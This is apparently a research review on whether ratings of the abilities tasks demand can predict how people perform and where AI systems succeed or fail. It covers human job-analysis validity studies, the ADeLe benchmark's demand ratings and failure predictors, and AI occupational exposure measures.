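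The ADeLe Team think it is inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their capabilities are uneven. The example suggests that both claims can be true if all the systems are uneven in the same way. Prunty and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The six systems in their study differed much less from each other than each system's levels differed across abilities, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed across work activities. Some of the unevenness may come from the scales, since the same level can be harder to reach on one scale than on another.

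A single index can predict failure on a task once the task is placed on its scale, but placing it normally requires results from several systems that have already tried the task. Ability ratings are meant to replace those results with information from a description of the task. A single scale also works poorly when it has to cover both people and AI. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which attempts to put human and AI performance on one scale, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty value suits both.

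The insurance company could reasonably start with a general index when choosing which system to buy. To decide which claims to give that system, it needs to know how the claims differ, which benchmark averages can't show. It could begin with a short list of abilities and keep the scale for each one only if removing it makes the predictions for new claims worse.

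## How well ability ratings have predicted human performance

Psychologists have tested ability ratings on people in two main ways. Some compared tasks to see whether the ratings predict how well people perform each one. Others compared jobs to see whether the ratings predict how job holders score on ability tests and how closely those scores match their performance at work.

### Predicting output on laboratory tasks

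Theologus and Fleishman compared their nine students' ratings of 38 laboratory tasks with the tasks' loadings, which measure how strongly each task is linked to an ability. The loadings came from a study of 400 people that Fleishman published in 1954.

Eight abilities had a matching factor, and the results varied. For arm-hand steadiness, the three tasks with the highest loadings also got the three highest ratings. For finger dexterity, all seven tasks with loadings above 0.30 were among the nine the students rated highest. But for wrist-finger speed, the students' ratings placed the two tapping tasks with the strongest link to that ability only near the middle of the 38 tasks. The students gave their two highest ratings for reaction time to the right tasks, but the reliability of their average ratings on that scale was 0.00, so another nine students might have chosen differently.

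Theologus and Fleishman then tried to predict how much people got done. For 27 of the tasks, they could convert the average result into units per second. In one task, for example, people tapped two plates 717 times in three minutes, or 3.98 times a second. The formula that fitted best was

output per second = 5.03 − 2.37 × gross body coordination − 0.96 × manual dexterity − 0.74 × arm-hand steadiness

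where each ability stands for the students' average rating. One more point of manual dexterity therefore lowers the predicted output by about one unit per second. The predictions correlated with the actual outputs at 0.69, or 0.64 after a correction for the small number of tasks.

The true correlation is probably lower. The correction allows for the three scales in the formula, but Theologus and Fleishman had tried six. Allowing for all six would lower the correlation to about 0.56. They had also chosen those six from the full list, partly by judging which ones made sense. They didn't test the formula on new tasks, but said someone should.

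The unit of output also differs from task to task. People place fewer pins per second than they make taps, partly because placing a pin takes more work. The formula may therefore predict how much work one unit takes rather than how well people do it, and it can't predict which attempts will fail.

### Sorting old experiments by ability

In vigilance tasks, people watch or listen for rare signals over a long period, and they usually detect fewer as time passes. In *Evaluation of an Abilities Classification System*, Levine, Romashko and Fleishman (1971) examined whether this decline depends on the main ability a task requires.

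The review drew 53 studies from a search of 195 articles. It assigned a task to an ability if that ability was rated at least 5 out of 7, or at least two points above the next highest. Perceptual speed, the ability to compare patterns quickly, and flexibility of closure, the ability to find a known pattern among distractions, each accounted for 25 sets of results. Only eight sets fell under selective attention or time sharing.

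Grouping the experiments by ability revealed patterns that pooling them would have hidden. In both large groups, people detected about 80% of the signals at the start and about 65% after an hour. Over the next half-hour, detection stayed at about 65% on the perceptual speed tasks but rose almost to its starting level on the flexibility of closure tasks. Signal frequency also mattered. With one or two signals a minute, detection declined gradually on perceptual speed tasks and did not decline on flexibility of closure tasks.

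The evidence for these differences is weak, though. Levine and colleagues drew the curves by eye and did not test whether chance could explain the differences. When they applied a stricter rule, which required a rating of at least 5 and a two-point lead, detection on flexibility of closure tasks no longer recovered. It fell throughout the 90 minutes, and faster towards the end. They also did not use the categories to predict the results of a new experiment.

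### Predicting test scores and validity

An employer can find out which ability tests suit a job by testing the people who hold it and comparing their scores with their performance, but many jobs have too few holders for that. Synthetic validation avoids this problem by combining evidence about the parts of the job. Johnson, Steel and colleagues (2010) argue for using it in *Validation Is Like Motor Oil*.

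One form of synthetic validation, called job component validity, uses formulas like those that McCormick's group fitted to work ratings from the Position Analysis Questionnaire. The formulas predict one of two figures for a test:

- the average score of the people who hold the job
- the test's validity coefficient, which is the correlation between job holders' scores and their performance.

*The Use of the Position Analysis Questionnaire (PAQ)* (McCormick, DeNisi and Shaw, 1977) summarises three studies that used the nine tests of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). The table gives the median correlation between predicted and actual figures.

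| Study | Jobs | Average test scores | Validity coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 90 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 1974 | 149 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 1977 | 163 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

McCormick and colleagues then applied formulas from the GATB to commercial tests of similar abilities. This was a harder trial because they had not fitted the formulas to those tests. Predicted and actual average scores still correlated at 0.53 to 0.74, depending on the ability. Correlations between predicted and actual validity coefficients ranged from −0.54 to 0.30, although the −0.54 came from only 13 jobs.

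Detailed information about each job helped predict the average scores. When McCormick and colleagues replaced each job's own ratings with the average for a family of similar jobs, the mean correlation fell from 0.66 to a little over 0.50. The result was almost the same with 20, 40 or 60 families.

They also tried a method closer to rating abilities directly. Industrial psychologists had judged how relevant each of 71 human attributes was to each element of work, and the researchers combined those judgements into a figure for each attribute in each job. The results were erratic. The figure for verbal comprehension correlated at 0.63 with job holders' average scores in clerical perception (spotting details in words and tables). The figure for visual perception correlated at −0.31 with their average scores in spatial aptitude, so spatial scores tended to be lower in jobs judged to need more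 visual perception. The data may be partly responsible, because 79 of the 202 jobs came from one company that had test results only for seven broad groups of jobs. Even so, the formulas fitted to real test scores were more dependable than the psychologists' judgements.

Other researchers have since used O\*NET's ratings for job component validity, and the National Research Council lists several examples. *Updating Occupational Ability Profiles with O\*NET Content Model Descriptors* (Allen, Tsacoumis and McCloy, 2011) used O\*NET data to update the occupational profiles in a career exploration tool. Such profiles can suggest occupations to someone who has taken the tests, but they don't show that people whose scores match a profile perform better.

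### Why validity is harder to predict

Average scores differ widely between jobs because education and hiring sort people into them. Accountants, for example, will do better at arithmetic than packers, and almost any sensible description of the two jobs will predict this. The average is also fairly stable if enough people have taken the test.

Validity coefficients, the correlations between test scores and job performance, are less stable. A study of one job may include only a few dozen people, and supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of how well those people work. Employers have also usually turned away the weakest applicants, which narrows the range of scores and weakens the correlation. McCormick and colleagues suggest that poor performance measures and restricted range likely explain their results.

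The two figures also measure different things. If every accountant in a firm is good enough at arithmetic, differences in arithmetic skill may not affect who does the job well. The average score will then be high and the validity close to zero, even though nobody could do the job without arithmetic. A low validity coefficient therefore doesn't prove that a high demand rating is wrong.

A more basic possibility is that a test's validity hardly varies between jobs. The ratings would then have no real differences to predict.

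### The dispute over situational specificity

Suppose a test's correlation with bookkeepers' performance is 0.10 in one company and 0.40 in another. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists took such differences as evidence that the two jobs differed in some way that job analysis had missed. Under this view, called situational specificity, each employer had to validate its tests on its own staff.

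From the 1970s, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of the variation was statistical error. If a test's true correlation with performance is r, the correlations found in samples of n people have a standard error of about

(1 − r²) ÷ √(n − 1)

With a true correlation of 0.25 and 70 people in each study, the standard error is 0.11. About 95% of studies would find correlations between 0.03 and 0.47 even if the job were identical at every company, so the two groups of bookkeepers might not differ.

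Schmidt and Hunter pooled many studies, a method called validity generalisation, and concluded that general mental ability predicts performance in practically all jobs. They still thought the content of a job mattered. In a 1980 analysis of General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) studies for the Employment Service, Hunter found that general ability predicted performance better in complex jobs, while psychomotor ability predicted it better in simple ones. Applying this finding only requires rating a job's complexity, which takes much less analysis than rating the job on 52 abilities.

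They also raised the average correlation to estimate what it would be if researchers could measure performance perfectly and test everyone who applied. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.25. If the performance ratings have a reliability of 0.60, dividing by the square root of 0.60 raises it to 0.32. If applicants' scores vary one and a half times as much as employees' scores, the usual correction for restricted range raises it again, to 0.46, so nearly half of the final figure comes from the corrections.

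Paul Sackett and his colleagues challenged the correction for range in 2022. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, explains their objection. Some studies test applicants, hire on the basis of the scores and measure performance later. Others test current employees who were not hired through that test. These employees' scores may vary almost as much as applicants' scores do, so applying the same correction to both kinds of study exaggerates how well the test predicts performance. Sackett and his colleagues reduced Schmidt and Hunter's standard estimate for general mental ability from 0.51 to 0.31.

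In *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), a National Research Council committee analysed 755 validity studies of the GATB. The average uncorrected validity of all three of the battery's combined scores (cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor) was lower in the 264 studies carried out after 1972 than in the earlier ones.

These findings weaken the claim that general ability strongly predicts performance. They don't restore situational specificity, because a lower average doesn't show that validity varies from job to job. The corrected figure is also less useful to managers than it looks, because they have to make decisions with the actual scores and people.

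### What matching adds for people

Some research suggests that experts can judge which kinds of test will be useful in a job. In *Predictor-based Taxonomy of Navy Ratings* (1988), Murphy compared four ways of judging this for 18 US Navy occupations. Three of them, judgements by senior petty officers, analyses of the tasks and results from earlier validity studies, agreed with each other significantly. The fourth, ability patterns from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, agreed less well. Murphy expected tests of perceptual-motor, problem-solving and information-processing skills to be much more useful in some occupations than in others, but left it to later research to check those predictions against job performance.

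Matching cognitive tests to a particular job often makes little difference to how well they predict performance. Weekley and colleagues cite research on the US military's aptitude battery, in which general combinations of tests usually predicted performance about as well as combinations designed for a particular job. They also cite Murphy's later argument that this result is expected when all the tests correlate with one another and with performance.

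A simplified example shows why. Suppose performance in a job depends equally on two abilities, and an employer has perfect tests of those two and of two others that the job doesn't need. All four abilities correlate with each other to the same degree. If the two relevant tests together correlate with performance at 0.50, the other choices give these results:

| Correlation between abilities | The two relevant tests | All four tests | The two irrelevant tests |
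|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |

When the abilities are strongly correlated, even the wrong tests predict performance fairly well, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at the others. In that case, careful job analysis raises the correlation between test scores and performance only from 0.48 to 0.50. It makes a large difference when the abilities are unrelated.

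*Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* (2023) directly tests matching workers to jobs, using data on 23,994 workers. A worker's tilt is the difference between two aptitude scores, such as verbal minus spatial. The researchers used O\*NET's ratings to find jobs with a similar tilt. For example, court reporters and proofreaders need more written comprehension than visualisation, while sheet metal workers and welders need the reverse.

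A verbal tilt had a correlation of 0.11 with performance in jobs that lean towards written comprehension, while a spatial tilt had a correlation of only 0.02 in jobs that lean towards visualisation. Across all 18 comparisons, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.12, and ten were positive and statistically significant. Matching people's tilts to their jobs therefore seems to have some effect, but even the largest correlation accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in performance.

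Measurement error probably hides part of the effect. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what the two abilities share but keeps the errors in both. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.70, their difference has a reliability of only 0.50. The ratings were also coarse in places. O\*NET's perceptual speed had to stand for two separate GATB aptitudes, one for noticing details in shapes and one for noticing them in text.

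Weekley and colleagues tested job analysis on personality traits because these are less closely related to each other than cognitive abilities are. Across 48 studies of 12,210 employees, they found a link between how important a trait was rated for a job and how well it predicted performance. The best ratings may have come from supervisors and from people who said they knew the job extremely well. The result needs to be replicated, because earlier studies of ratings for interviews and office exercises had mostly found no such link. But it fits the pattern in the table, where choosing the right attributes matters more when they are less correlated.

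### Why AI may be different

Scores on different benchmarks are also strongly correlated across AI systems, so a general score may be enough for choosing between systems, as it often is for choosing between job applicants.

Most research on hiring compares workers who do the same job to find out which of them does it better. A company deciding which tasks to give a single AI system instead wants to know which ones it will fail. The laboratory study by Theologus and Fleishman is closer to this problem because it compared tasks, but it predicted speed rather than failure.

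Hiring studies also include few people who lack an ability the job requires, because employers try not to hire them. Research on employees therefore can't show how useful it would be to predict the failures that occur when an AI system lacks a required ability.

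## Predicting AI success and failure from rated task demands

Researchers can collect plenty of AI failures by giving a language model thousands of questions that it is likely to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on all 16,108 rated questions in ADeLe and recorded each success and failure. This is the most direct test so far of whether rated demands predict AI failure. They released a preprint in March 2025 and published the work in *Nature*, with further checks, in April 2026.

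### The questions and their levels

The questions come from 20 benchmarks and cover 63 tasks, including logic puzzles, law school admission questions, medical calculations and predicting the products of chemical reactions. Zhou and colleagues looked for benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences and added some from other reputable sources. They rejected benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 already scored 75% or more. They also required every question to have an objectively right answer that a language model could check, which ruled out tasks with long answers or several valid ones.

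This gave them 21,996 questions. They had GPT-4o score each one for ambiguity, objectivity and the accuracy of its recorded answer, and dropped the 16% that got the worst possible score on any of these. A human judge checked 50 questions whose recorded answers GPT-4o had marked as surely wrong, and agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and could not tell in the rest. Some recorded answers in the final set may therefore still be wrong, and demand ratings could not predict failures that are marking errors.

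Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to answer a level 3 question, one in 1,000 a level 4 question, and so on. If the rubrics achieve this, a shortfall of one level in logical reasoning is comparable to a shortfall of one level in scientific knowledge, which O*NET's scales do not guarantee. But they based the rule on statistics about how many people reach each stage of education. Those statistics suit the knowledge scales, but the researchers relied on judgement to extend the rule to abilities such as attention.

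### Turning results into ability levels

To measure one ability of one model, Zhou and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Take all the questions at one demand level for that ability, and discard any with a higher level on another scale.
2. Calculate the share of the remaining questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Do the same for the other levels.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results.
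5. Find the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. This is the model's ability.

For knowledge of natural sciences, the first step left 3,785 questions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of them correctly, and its measured ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower the model's score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at level 5 would not change. The advantage of measuring ability rather than the percentage of correct answers is that ability doesn't depend on how many questions the test has at each level.

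A model with an ability of 4.3 will still get many questions at level 4 wrong. A company that needs 95% of claims handled correctly has to find the level where the curve reaches 95%, which could be much lower. There may be no such level, since some curves start well below 100% even where the demand is zero.

When a curve is steep, as it is for attention and for knowing what one knows, a question's level on that scale separates likely successes from likely failures quite sharply. The curves for knowledge of social sciences are flatter, so a high rating there is a weaker sign of failure.

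One weakness of the method is that the same question can count towards more than one curve. If a question is rated 3 for both logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, a failure caused by a lack of one ability also lowers the estimate of the other. This overlap is common. The curves for applied science, formal science and everyday knowledge use 17,682 results in total, which is more than the number of questions in ADeLe.

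Some curves are also based on little data. For most models, the curve for understanding other minds uses only 343 questions, with 13 at the highest level. Some abilities are estimated to be above 5, the highest rating on the scale. Those estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve, including an assumption that success falls to zero by level 20.

### Comparing the two profiles

Zhou and colleagues give a simple example of how to use an ability profile. A system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0.

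| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The comparison predicts failure because the system falls two levels short on the second ability. It also suggests improving that ability or making that part of the task easier.

Job analysis would lead us to expect this sequence. However, the best-known results from ADeLe come from a predictor that learns directly from the demand ratings which questions a model tends to get wrong. It does not use ability profiles.

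The *Nature* supplement does test a formula that compares the profiles. For each ability, it turns the difference between the system's level and the demand into a chance of success:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(demand − ability))

It then combines the 18 chances and the chance of guessing correctly into a kind of average. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.757, so the comparison helps distinguish successes from failures. But that version's probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

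In the example above, the formula would also predict success on a task that Zhou and colleagues use to illustrate failure. The chances for the four abilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and the same kind of average, leaving out guessing, gives 57%. The average lets strong abilities make up for the weak one, whereas in their example the weakest ability determines the outcome.

### The trained predictor and its rivals

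The main predictor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the ratings, such as whether the logical reasoning rating is above 3, and ends with an estimate of the chance of success. The forest averages these estimates. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of the 15 models. Each forest's inputs were the 18 demand ratings and the rating for unguessability, the chance that a guess would be wrong.

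They compared the ratings-based predictor with two that use the text of the question. One was a random forest that used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success. Training took 4 seconds for the ratings-based predictor, 160 seconds for the random forest and 300 hours for the language model, although rating the questions also takes computing time.

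Each predictor faced three tests:

- **Familiar tasks:** the predictor trained on nine-tenths of the questions and predicted the rest.
- **New tasks:** the researchers held back whole tasks from training.
- **New benchmarks:** they held back whole benchmarks.

The table shows the average AUROC for the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models. The calibration error is in brackets. It is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates across groups of predictions with similar predicted chances of success, with more weight on larger groups.

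| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Text embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures, though they are better calibrated. Their advantage grows as the questions become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing, probably because they had learned which words were associated with failure in the old benchmarks. The main argument for rating abilities is that a demand for level 4 reasoning can mean the same thing in a chemistry question as in a legal one.

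Both measures in the table are necessary. A predictor that gave every familiar question the same chance of success, equal to the model's overall success rate, would have almost no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

### Why reasoning models are harder to predict

The averages don't show how results differ between kinds of model. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out their working at length before they answer. The table shows the preprint's results for three reasoning models and two large models that answer directly.

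| Model | Questions answered correctly | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Predictions for GPT-4o and Llama are nearly as good on new benchmarks as on new tasks, but AUROC falls by about 0.1 for the reasoning models.

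Zhou and colleagues blame limitations in the data. ADeLe has few extremely hard questions, and the best models still get a good share of the level 5 questions right, so the predictor has too few examples at the demand levels where those models usually fail. The benchmarks also cover different combinations of demands, so holding one out can leave the predictor with no similar examples to learn from. Zhou and colleagues expect a larger and more varied set of questions to close much of the gap.

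That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of model. DeepSeek's 32B model and GPT-4o answered similar shares of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o's performance on new benchmarks was much easier to predict. Perhaps long chains of reasoning change which demands cause failure, in ways that vary between benchmarks. Since the leading systems now reason this way, 0.7 is probably a better guide than GPT-4o's 0.83 to what a company could expect.

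### What an AUROC of 0.75 means in practice

A predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 ranks a random success above a random failure three times out of four. But a manager deciding which tasks to hand over doesn't receive them in pairs of one success and one failure.

Suppose the insurance company's agent would handle 800 of 1,000 claims correctly and get 200 wrong. The company can afford to have people handle 200 claims, so it gives them the ones with the lowest predicted chance of success. The table shows roughly what would happen if the risk scores of the successes and the failures both followed bell curves with the same spread.

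| AUROC | Failures among the 200 claims sent to people | Failures among the 800 left to the agent | Claims people must handle to catch 180 of the 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 40 | 160 | 900 |
| 0.70 | 78 | 122 | 740 |
| 0.75 | 89 | 111 | 680 |
| 0.84 | 113 | 87 | 540 |

If the predictor has an AUROC of 0.75, the company catches more than twice as many failures as it would by choosing claims at random, and the agent's success rate on its remaining claims rises from 80% to 86%. This would be worthwhile if mistakes were cheap to correct. But if the company has to catch nine failures in ten, people must handle about two-thirds of the claims, and the company loses most of the time it saved by using the agent.

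A manager relying on intuition might predict AI success and failure less accurately than one using rated task demands. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecasting exercise by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance, and a study by Vafa and colleagues in which people expected too much of larger models. Neither used ADeLe's questions, so the results aren't directly comparable.

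Calibration matters when the company sets a risk threshold for human checks. If a wrong decision costs $500 and a check costs $50, checking saves money whenever the chance of failure is above 10%, assuming the check always finds the error. With a calibration error of 0.04, a predicted risk of 8% could easily be a real risk of 12%. The company would then skip some claims that it should check.

### How much comes from length, familiarity and guessing

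Three of the predictor's inputs, volume (length), atypicality (unfamiliarity) and unguessability, don't describe abilities. If they accounted for most of the predictor's accuracy, the results would be poor evidence that rating abilities is useful. The supplement to the *Nature* version therefore reports the predictor's results with different sets of inputs.

| Inputs to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
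|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Without volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On familiar tasks, a predictor using only the ratings for volume, atypicality and unguessability achieves about 70% of the full predictor's improvement over guessing. But removing these three ratings from the full predictor hardly worsens its predictions, because the other ratings provide much of the same information. For example, a question that needs advanced physics is often also long and unusual.

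The second row is the most relevant to the insurance company because its claims are not multiple-choice questions and so differ little in how easy they are to guess. Encouragingly, the ability and knowledge ratings work almost as well alone. However, removing the volume scale doesn't remove every effect of length, which may also have influenced GPT-4o's other ratings.

The bottom row is a harder baseline to beat, for which Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The full set of ratings beats this single number by about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks, and by about 0.05 on new benchmarks. In the insurance example, that advantage means catching 89 failures instead of 78.

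The single rating even did slightly better on new benchmarks than the preprint's full predictor for two of the DeepSeek reasoning models, those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. However, predictions from the detailed ratings had about half the average calibration error on both new tasks and new benchmarks, and the detailed ratings can suggest why a task is hard. A company that only wants to know which unfamiliar tasks are risky should still try the single question first, because it is much cheaper.

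The six most useful ratings were unguessability, knowing what one knows, knowledge of formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. On new benchmarks, these six predicted success and failure nearly as well as all 19, so a short list may be enough, but it is difficult to choose in advance. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each family of models and found that knowledge of natural sciences and spatial reasoning were among the five most important ratings for the DeepSeek models but not for the Llama models. They advise against choosing scales based on one set of models or benchmarks.

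The quality of the ratings mattered more than their number. AUROC on new benchmarks fell from 0.747 to 0.714 when the small model Llama 3.1 8B did the rating instead of GPT-4o. Dropping 13 of the 19 ratings lowered AUROC by less.

### Telling hard benchmarks from hard questions

A good AUROC across many benchmarks doesn't show that a predictor can find the hard cases within one kind of work. Suppose half the questions come from an easy benchmark, where a model succeeds 90% of the time, and half from a hard one, where it succeeds 50%. A predictor that uses only the benchmark each question comes from will have an AUROC of 0.74 over the whole set, but will do no better than chance within each benchmark.

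ADeLe's demand ratings could predict success partly by indicating which benchmark a question comes from. For example, questions with unfamiliar content and high demands for natural science may mostly come from the chemistry benchmark. The random forest can then learn that a model does badly on such questions without learning which of them are hardest. Holding whole benchmarks out of training prevents the forest from learning their success rates directly, but the ratings may still indicate which new benchmarks are harder overall.

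This matters to the insurance company because it already knows that its agent will handle claims and needs to know which ones the agent will mishandle. Claims probably differ much less from each other than chemistry does from reading comprehension. Before relying on the method, the company should calculate AUROC separately for each kind of claim and compare the predictor with the agent's past success rate on that kind.

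### Explaining failures after they happen

Demand ratings can also help diagnose past failures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got close to full marks on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of harder competition problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could use these results to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't.

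Zhou and colleagues rated GSM8K at the low end of the reasoning scales. They rated the easy half of OlymMATH mostly around level 3 for reasoning, and more of the hard half at level 4. The model's ability is near these levels, where its success curve is steepest, so a small rise in demand causes a large fall in success.

They used the same approach on *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. Performance collapsed as the number of discs grew, and the paper's critics and supporters disagreed about whether this showed a failure of reasoning. According to the ratings, extra discs mainly increased volume, while the reasoning demand stayed at about levels 2 to 4.

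If an agent fails on sixty-page claims because of their length, the company could split them into parts, but that won't help if the agent fails because the policy's rules are hard to apply. Zhou and colleagues proposed these explanations when they already knew the results. A stronger test would be to shorten the task while keeping the reasoning the same, and see whether performance recovers.

### How far the results apply to current systems

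The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025, and the weakest, Babbage-002, answered only 10% of the questions correctly. Current systems are far more capable, so the AUROC figures describe how predictable an earlier generation was. Prunty and colleagues have since used demand-rated questions to profile six systems from Google and OpenAI, but they did this to compare work activities rather than predict individual failures.

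A company could repeat the procedure with a current model by running it on ADeLe, marking the answers and training a new random forest. Zhou and colleagues also made a shorter version of ADeLe, with 6,179 questions, by removing many that had nearly the same demands as others. The shorter version produced similar ability profiles for the original 15 models.

The larger difficulty is that a strong model may not fail often enough. The o1 model got about 2,500 of the 16,108 questions wrong. A model that answered 98% correctly would leave only about 320 failures for learning the effects of 19 ratings, and some of those would be marking errors. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and re-rating anything now rated 5 or higher on a scale from 5 to 10, which would keep old and new results comparable.

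ADeLe's questions are self-contained texts with one right answer, so adding more of them would not make the test resemble most office work. An AI agent doing insurance work may have to open several files, ask the customer for a missing document and decide when it has enough information. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ADeLe has few tests of interaction or of decisions that adapt to events. Deciding whether a policy covers a claim is fairly close to ADeLe's questions, but drafting a tactful reply is not, because many replies would be acceptable.

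Even perfect demand ratings would leave some failures unpredicted. Two wordings of the same question normally get the same ratings, but a model may answer one correctly and the other wrongly. Many models also give different answers when asked the same question twice. The company can estimate how often this happens by running its agent several times on the same claims. If the agent succeeds on a claim in only half the runs, no rating of that claim can predict the next result.

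A system may also have the necessary ability but not use it as intended. The supplement to the *Nature* paper says that propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, would need their own scales. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors, who admits to a likely bias in its favour, calls adding such scales a particularly exciting extension of the method.

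## Matching AI systems to occupations and workplace activities

Most researchers who match AI to work rate units such as O\*NET's occupations and activities, which are broader than the single questions ADeLe rates. Economists and computer scientists who build exposure measures do much of this research.

### Exposure measures built from abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started with ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling. They recruited people online to judge which of O\*NET's 52 abilities each application is related to. An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its links to the ten applications, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average over all the abilities:

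exposure = Σ(A × L × I) ÷ Σ(L × I)

where I is the ability's importance to the occupation and L is the level the occupation requires, which Felten and colleagues call "prevalence".

This formula uses the required level as a weight, which has the opposite effect from the one needed to predict failure. Suppose written comprehension has an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 1. A job that requires written comprehension at level 2, with an importance of 4, and arm-hand steadiness at level 3, with an importance of 3, has an exposure of 3.4. If the job instead required written comprehension at level 5, its exposure would rise to 4.4, even though an AI system is more likely to misread harder texts. The increase is reasonable in an index of how much of a job lies in areas where AI is advancing, but it would mislead anyone using the index to predict failure.

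Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) add in *AI and jobs* that the links between applications and abilities come from the general perceptions of an online crowd, which may oversimplify what jobs require. Someone recruited online can see that language modelling is related to reading, but probably doesn't know how hard a text has to be before a model misreads it.

Tolan and colleagues (2021) used AI benchmarks instead of a list of applications. They linked work tasks to benchmarks through the 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo and Vold had compiled, which let them estimate exposure even for tasks that nobody had built an AI application for. But they measured how much research activity each benchmark attracted, not how well systems scored on it, and a benchmark can attract a lot of research because systems still do badly on it.

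### Exposure measures built from tasks

Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had raters judge the work directly, without using abilities. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 O\*NET tasks, and human annotators rated some of them. The raters separated tasks that would need only the model from those that would need extra software.

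Each occupation then got three scores. The first, α, counts only the tasks for which the model alone is enough. β adds half credit for tasks that need extra software, and ζ adds full credit for them. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which three need only the model and four need extra software, its scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In practice, an occupation's core tasks count twice as much as its supplementary ones.

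A task can meet the time criterion even if the AI system often fails at it. Suppose a claims handler takes 20 minutes to write a reply. With an AI system, the handler spends two minutes reading a draft and writes the reply from scratch if the draft is wrong. If a quarter of the drafts are wrong, the average time falls to seven minutes. If 40% are wrong, it is ten minutes, half the original time, and the task still counts as exposed. But if the company sent the drafts out unread, the wrong ones would go out too.

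### Checks against use and employment

Researchers can compare these ratings with what people use AI for. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that 68% of Claude use was for tasks rated fully feasible, meaning that a language model alone could halve the time they take, according to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings.

The ratings therefore seem to partly reflect where people find AI useful. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the work people might bring to Claude is rated fully feasible. If 68% of it were, a measure with no predictive value would also reach 68%. Use is also different from success, since people tend to stop bringing a system tasks that it does badly, and a conversation that ends in a wrong answer still counts as use.

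Two of the studies Putka and colleagues reviewed come closer to measuring success. Appel and colleagues (2026) estimated how often Claude succeeded at each kind of task and weighted the results by the share of a worker's time the task takes. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) analyzed conversations from Microsoft's Copilot, recording whether the AI completed the activity and how much of it the AI covered. These success rates are averages, so they don't show which instances of a task will fail.

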